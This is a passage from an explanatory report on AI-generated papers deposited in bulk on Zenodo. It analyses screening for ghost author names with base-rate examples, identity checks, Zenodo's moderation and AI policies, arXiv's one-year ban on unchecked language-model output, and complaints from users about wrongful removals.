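Zenodo already limits automated requests to keep its site stable. *Why is my IP address blocked?* explains that Zenodo may block an internet address whose requests disrupt the site for other users. A program that uploaded 27 records a day would need only about 108 requests a day, far too few to cause such disruption.

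### Verifying identity

Anyone with an email address can register for an ORCID number, so having one does not prove that a researcher exists. The number is more useful when it has a history, such as papers that publishers have added or a job that a university has confirmed. A depositor can also look up a real person's number and add it to a record. To prevent that, Zenodo would have to ask each listed author to sign in and approve the paper.

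Such a rule would make invented authors much harder to use, because the depositor would have to create and maintain an account for each one. It would also seriously burden honest depositors, because some papers have hundreds of authors and some older papers have authors who have died. Zenodo could limit the requirement to recent papers from new accounts, but depositors could then evade it by entering a false publication date.

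Checking only the depositor is easier. In *What can I do to avoid spam detection?*, Zenodo encourages people to register with an institutional email address and says it receives very little spam from those who do. But such an address may not rule out invented authors, since the holder of the ResearchGate profile with 35 papers and several apparently invented co-authors had a university address.

Knowing who the depositor is would still be useful, since it gives the repository someone to question. But requiring an institutional address would exclude independent and retired researchers and make stolen or borrowed university accounts more valuable to fraudsters.

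In May 2025, Retraction Watch reported that STM, the trade association for scientific publishers, thought a better identification system for authors, reviewers and editors could reduce fraud. Only author identification would apply to a repository like Zenodo, which has no reviewers or editors to impersonate.

### Screening for ghost names

Brzozowski and Chung propose using ghost names as a detection tool. How reliable a match is depends on how many real people have the name.

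An example with assumed numbers shows why. Suppose that 1% of a repository's deposits are AI-generated. Elena Vasquez is listed on 4.7% of those, the same share as in the 1,655 records, and on one genuine deposit in 50,000. The probability that a deposit with her name is AI-generated is then

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.047}{0.01 \times 0.047 + 0.99 \times 0.00002} \approx 0.96$$

A match is therefore very likely to be correct, but the check misses more than 95% of the generated deposits because they don't list her. The next table compares her name with a more common one, which appears on 4.5% of generated deposits and one genuine deposit in 1,000. The counts are for a million deposits.

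| | Elena Vasquez | Commoner name |
|---|---|---|
| Generated deposits with the name | 470 | 450 |
| Genuine deposits with the name | 20 | 990 |
| Chance that a match is generated | 96% | 31% |
| Generated deposits that the check misses | 95.3% | 95.5% |

The two names appear almost equally often in the generated papers, but more than two-thirds of the matches for the more common name are false positives. Liam Chen had about the same share of the Zenodo records, although nobody has measured how often real researchers with that name deposit papers.

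The 96% is also uncertain. If only one deposit in 1,000 were generated, it would fall to 70%. The 4.7% comes from a single collection, whose depositor may have used the same prompt hundreds of times. If the name Elena Vasquez appeared on only 0.1% of generated deposits across the whole repository, a match would be only 34% likely to be generated. Anyone who heard about the check could also avoid it by telling the model not to use the name.

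Searching for pairs of names would protect more real people, but it would catch few of the records. Marcus Chen is on no more than 17 of the 1,655, so a search for him together with Elena Vasquez would have found at most about 1% of them.

Combining a name with a different kind of evidence works better. If every generated deposit were labelled a journal article but had no publisher's DOI, and 5% of genuine deposits also fit that description, only 17% of the deposits with this feature would be generated. Among those that also carry the more common name, the figure would be 90%, assuming the feature and the name are unrelated among genuine deposits. The two signs together would justify asking a moderator to look, though neither would alone.

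The low coverage matters less when each match starts an investigation. Brzozowski and Chung followed ghost names to two journal titles, and those titles to 1,655 records, of which only 77 listed Elena Vasquez. A moderator who finds a suspicious paper could similarly examine everything else from the same account.

Even a fairly accurate check could be unpleasant for real people with these names. The 20 genuine deposits in the example might come from four researchers called Elena Vasquez, each of whom would come under suspicion five times. Most of the names the study tracked are Hispanic, Chinese, Nigerian or Slavic, so a longer list would mean extra checks mainly for researchers from those backgrounds. If a repository automatically hid or removed a real researcher's papers, that person could lose citations or miss a funder's deadline, and a public removal notice might look like a finding of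 misconduct.

A repository could reduce the harm by checking each person only once and by never removing a paper because of a name alone. It would also need other checks for papers that use real people's names, such as the article Spinellis found under his own name.

### Zenodo's rules at the time of the uploads

Zenodo could remove the 1,655 records without a new rule. The earlier wording of *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* already excluded fake publishing, very low-quality machine-generated content and bulk journal deposits without permission. The current version gives more specific examples, including raw AI output submitted as a research paper and journals that present articles as peer-reviewed without a verifiable review process.

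Neither version has a date. Sharks (2026) dates the current content rules and the separate AI policy to 27 April 2026 in *Loud Exclusion at Repository Scale*, a complaint from a user whose account Zenodo closed. If that is right, Zenodo introduced the more detailed rules when the uploads were nearly over.

| Rule or practice | Date | In force during the uploads? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower search ranking for unapproved users | July 2022 | Yes |
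| Exclusion of fake publishing | Before the 2026 revision | Apparently |
| Permission for bulk journal deposits | Before the 2026 revision | Apparently |
| Exclusion of machine-generated content that is not research | Before the 2026 revision | Apparently |
| Detailed policy on generative AI | 27 April 2026, according to Sharks | Only for the last four days of April |

Zenodo's AI policy, *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?*, permits AI for tasks such as editing, translation and writing code, provided that people did the underlying research. It lists bulk submissions of AI-generated content across several records as unsuitable, which would cover the 1,655 if a language model did write them. Zenodo expects depositors to disclose substantial use of AI, but does not remove a record only because they didn't. This is sensible, since many researchers may not think to mention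 it, but a moderator must then find some other fault with a paper to remove it.

Zenodo's staff knew about the wider problem before March 2026. *The dark corners of open science* (Ioannidis and Gruenpeter, 2025), the summary of a talk at CERN in September 2025, lists AI-generated content and predatory journals among the threats to open repositories. It recommends better machine-learning classifiers and moderation by the research community.

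On 13 April 2026, in the middle of the uploads, Zenodo announced improvements to its platform. The announcement, *Latest platform improvements and updates* (Guglielmetto-Chaleard, 2026), includes no new screening. One new feature, which lets users filter search results by publication date, could make false dates more effective. If the filter uses the date that depositors type in, a paper uploaded in 2026 but dated 2021 would appear among the older work.

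### How Zenodo reviews uploads

Zenodo publishes first and reviews afterwards. Nielsen (2022) explained in *Fighting spam - safe listing*, when Zenodo introduced its list of approved users, that new users would still get a DOI instantly, but their records would rank below other people's until a human had reviewed the account. He wanted to give the software more time to catch spam without delaying honest researchers. The first list included everyone who had signed in through ORCID or GitHub, a site for sharing code.

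Zenodo's team was working on software for these reviews by 2021, when it presented a poster, *Spam detection using neural networks*, at a conference on repositories. According to *How does Zenodo deal with spam?*, the current system combines simple rules, outside data and models trained on content that people have labelled. It can approve, moderate or block users, and it can review accounts again later. Human moderators work alongside it.

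Zenodo's *AI Usage Notice v1.0*, last revised on 31 July 2026, states that Zenodo trains its models only on published metadata, such as titles, descriptions and keywords, and not on the uploaded files. This protects depositors' data but could make disguised papers hard to recognise. Advertisements for products or gambling sites are usually obvious from their metadata, but a language model can easily write a plausible title and abstract.

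Zenodo's advice to honest users shows how well a false record can fit in. *What can I do to avoid spam detection?* recommends specific titles, descriptive abstracts and proper human names for the authors, and "Elena Vasquez" meets the last requirement. Zenodo also recommends links to related work, which the 1,655 records lacked.

Zenodo's moderators are not experts in the subjects they moderate, so the site leaves judgments of quality to researchers, who curate their own collections, called "communities". This is reasonable for a site that covers every discipline, but it doesn't explain why the 1,655 records stayed online until at least May. A moderator doesn't need to know materials science to notice that an untraceable journal has suddenly deposited hundreds of papers.

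Zenodo has begun to automate some checks of this kind. In August 2026, according to a post on the same page as *Zenodo performance*, it added software that compares records with the descriptions of the projects that funded them. Zenodo estimated that this would speed up about 40% of the manual work. The checks apply only to communities for EU-funded projects, so they would not cover a supposed journal article deposited elsewhere on the site.

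### Removal, and the response to the study

OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025) explains that since December 2025, depositors have been able to delete a Zenodo record themselves within 30 days of publishing it. After that, they can ask Zenodo to delete it. A removal notice, known as a tombstone page, replaces the deleted record. By the time the preprint came out in June, the depositor of the 1,655 records could no longer have deleted any of them without Zenodo's help.

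Repositories can also remove everything from one account at once. *Content Moderation*, a guide for the staff of another repository, KCWorks, explains that blocking a user removes all of that person's works from search results and replaces each with a tombstone page. If only a few accounts uploaded the 1,655 records, Zenodo could probably remove them all in minutes. It would then make sense to notify the databases that might have copied them.

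Zenodo, CERN and DataCite do not appear to have responded publicly to the study. Maiberg's article quotes none of them. Zenodo's blog posts from May to September 2026 covered an accidental exposure of user accounts, new features and the site's slow performance, but not the study. Brzozowski and Chung do not say in the preprint whether they reported the records to Zenodo.

It is also unknown whether the 1,655 records are still online. They were active when Brzozowski and Chung checked in May 2026, and nobody seems to have published a later check. Zenodo may have removed them without announcing it, as it does not normally publicise individual removals. Anyone with the DOIs could find out by opening them. If a record has been removed, its tombstone page can give the date and reason.

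### The one-year ban at arXiv

The preprint server arXiv, used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, has taken a more public approach. In a post on X that TechSpot dates to 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, chair of its computer science section, announced a one-year ban that applies when a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model wrote. 404 Media quoted his examples, which include references to non-existent papers and leftover chatbot comments, such as an offer to make further changes to a summary.

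Dietterich wrote that after a ban, authors would have to get each paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before submitting it to arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder policy to CERN Courier (2026), under which arXiv would impose this condition in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and would typically lift it after three such papers. He also presented the ban as enforcing existing standards rather than as a new rule.

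Unlike Zenodo, arXiv holds suspicious submissions for review before posting them. A detection program or a moderator flags them, and readers can report any that get through. CERN Courier reports that the number of submissions held for review has risen even faster than the rejection rate, which strains staff and volunteer moderators.

Critics doubt that arXiv can enforce the ban consistently. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, cited an estimate that thousands of manuscripts with invented references will appear on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. At two hours each, 3,000 cases a year would occupy three or four people full-time. Richardson added that punishing only a few offenders would save work but give the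 others little reason to stop.

Anna Abalkina, who studies hijacked journals, was more positive. She told Times Higher Education that academic publishing has many rules but few means of enforcing them, and that the ban is aimed mainly at paper mills. Her argument has some force even if enforcement is patchy, because a ban is a severe penalty for a genuine researcher and is easy to avoid by checking that one's references exist.

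A ban like this would probably have done little about the Zenodo records. Those papers cite real work, so they would pass the test arXiv emphasises most, although some might contain other obvious traces of a chatbot. Suspending an apparently fictitious author such as Elena Vasquez for a year would have no effect, so the penalty would have to apply to the person who submitted the paper, who could try again with a new account and new author names.

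The ban also raises the question of consent. According to CERN Courier, arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, but only if they agreed to be listed. Sigurðsson said that adding people without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to their institutions. But an invented co-author has no institution.

Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that suitable tools exist, but that testing and deploying them takes a lot of work for something users will soon learn to get around. A check for ghost names would have the same problem, since the names change between model versions and are easy to replace.

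### Complaints about removed deposits

Some users say Zenodo removes too much. Sharks reports that Zenodo closed the account behind the Crimson Hexagonal Archive, a collection of literary and theoretical work, on 19 June 2026 and removed about 870 works. In an email, Zenodo reportedly described the works as "substantially AI-generated without a verifiable research basis" and called the decision final. The public notice gave a vaguer reason, that the content was out of scope.

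This is Sharks's own account, and Zenodo has not published its side. Sharks acknowledges using AI but says that the research was human, citing a doctorate in comparative literature and roughly ten years of work on the project. The archive also included poems and contributions from other people, who, according to Sharks, received no warning. Sharks complains that Zenodo never explained which records it had examined or how it had applied its distinction between AI-assisted research and raw AI output to such varied material. Sharks does not object to the distinction itself.

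The archive's size is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it isn't enough to decide the case. A non-expert moderator could hardly assess 870 works one by one, and a small sample might miss the best or the worst of them. Sharks's procedural complaint is a good one, because naming a few records that broke the rules would have taken Zenodo little time and given the user something specific to answer.

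Sharks also cites two complaints from February 2026 on Zenodo's public issue tracker. One user reported that Zenodo had automatically classified an account as spam and removed a theoretical physics paper. Another reported that an account and its records had disappeared without explanation. Nobody has independently confirmed either complaint. If they are accurate, Zenodo was already blocking accounts the month before it accepted 991 records that named the two journals. Another user, Lucente, later joined the discussion of Sharks's complaint to draw attention to a separate dispute with Zenodo (*External Reference and Public Measurement on the Zenodo GitHub Repository*, 2026).

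Zenodo says in *What if I was wrongly blocked for spam?* that its software and moderators can make mistakes because of the volume of submissions, and it offers to restore legitimate accounts and their content. That offer is hard to reconcile with an email calling a decision final, though Zenodo may treat spam and AI-generated content differently.

Mistakes could also affect later decisions. Sharks quotes a Zenodo help page as saying that Zenodo trains its classifier on removed spam, and argues that Zenodo will accept an increasingly narrow range of work. If Zenodo wrongly labels unusual research as spam, the classifier could learn to reject similar work. Sharks offers no measurements to show that this has happened, and Zenodo could correct the labels whenever it restores an account.

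When most deposits are genuine, even an accurate classifier can flag more genuine deposits than generated ones. Suppose it catches 90% of generated deposits and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. If 1% of a million deposits are generated, it will flag 9,000 of those and 9,900 genuine ones. Removing everything it flags would harm more honest depositors than dishonest ones. Having people review all 18,900 would be a large but manageable job.

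Openness matters most to researchers who have nowhere else to put their work. Zenodo was set up partly for people without a repository of their own, and many of them also lack an institutional address or a well-known journal. Strict identity checks would burden them most. Dataverse, whose software other institutions use to run data repositories, says that letting anyone sign up and publish inherently carries some risk of abuse.

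Zenodo can stay open to unknown researchers without accepting every claim they make about a journal. It could publish a paper immediately as an unreviewed deposit and withhold the journal's name until someone confirms it. Honest authors would still get a working DOI that day, while a false record would lack the publication history that makes it look credible.
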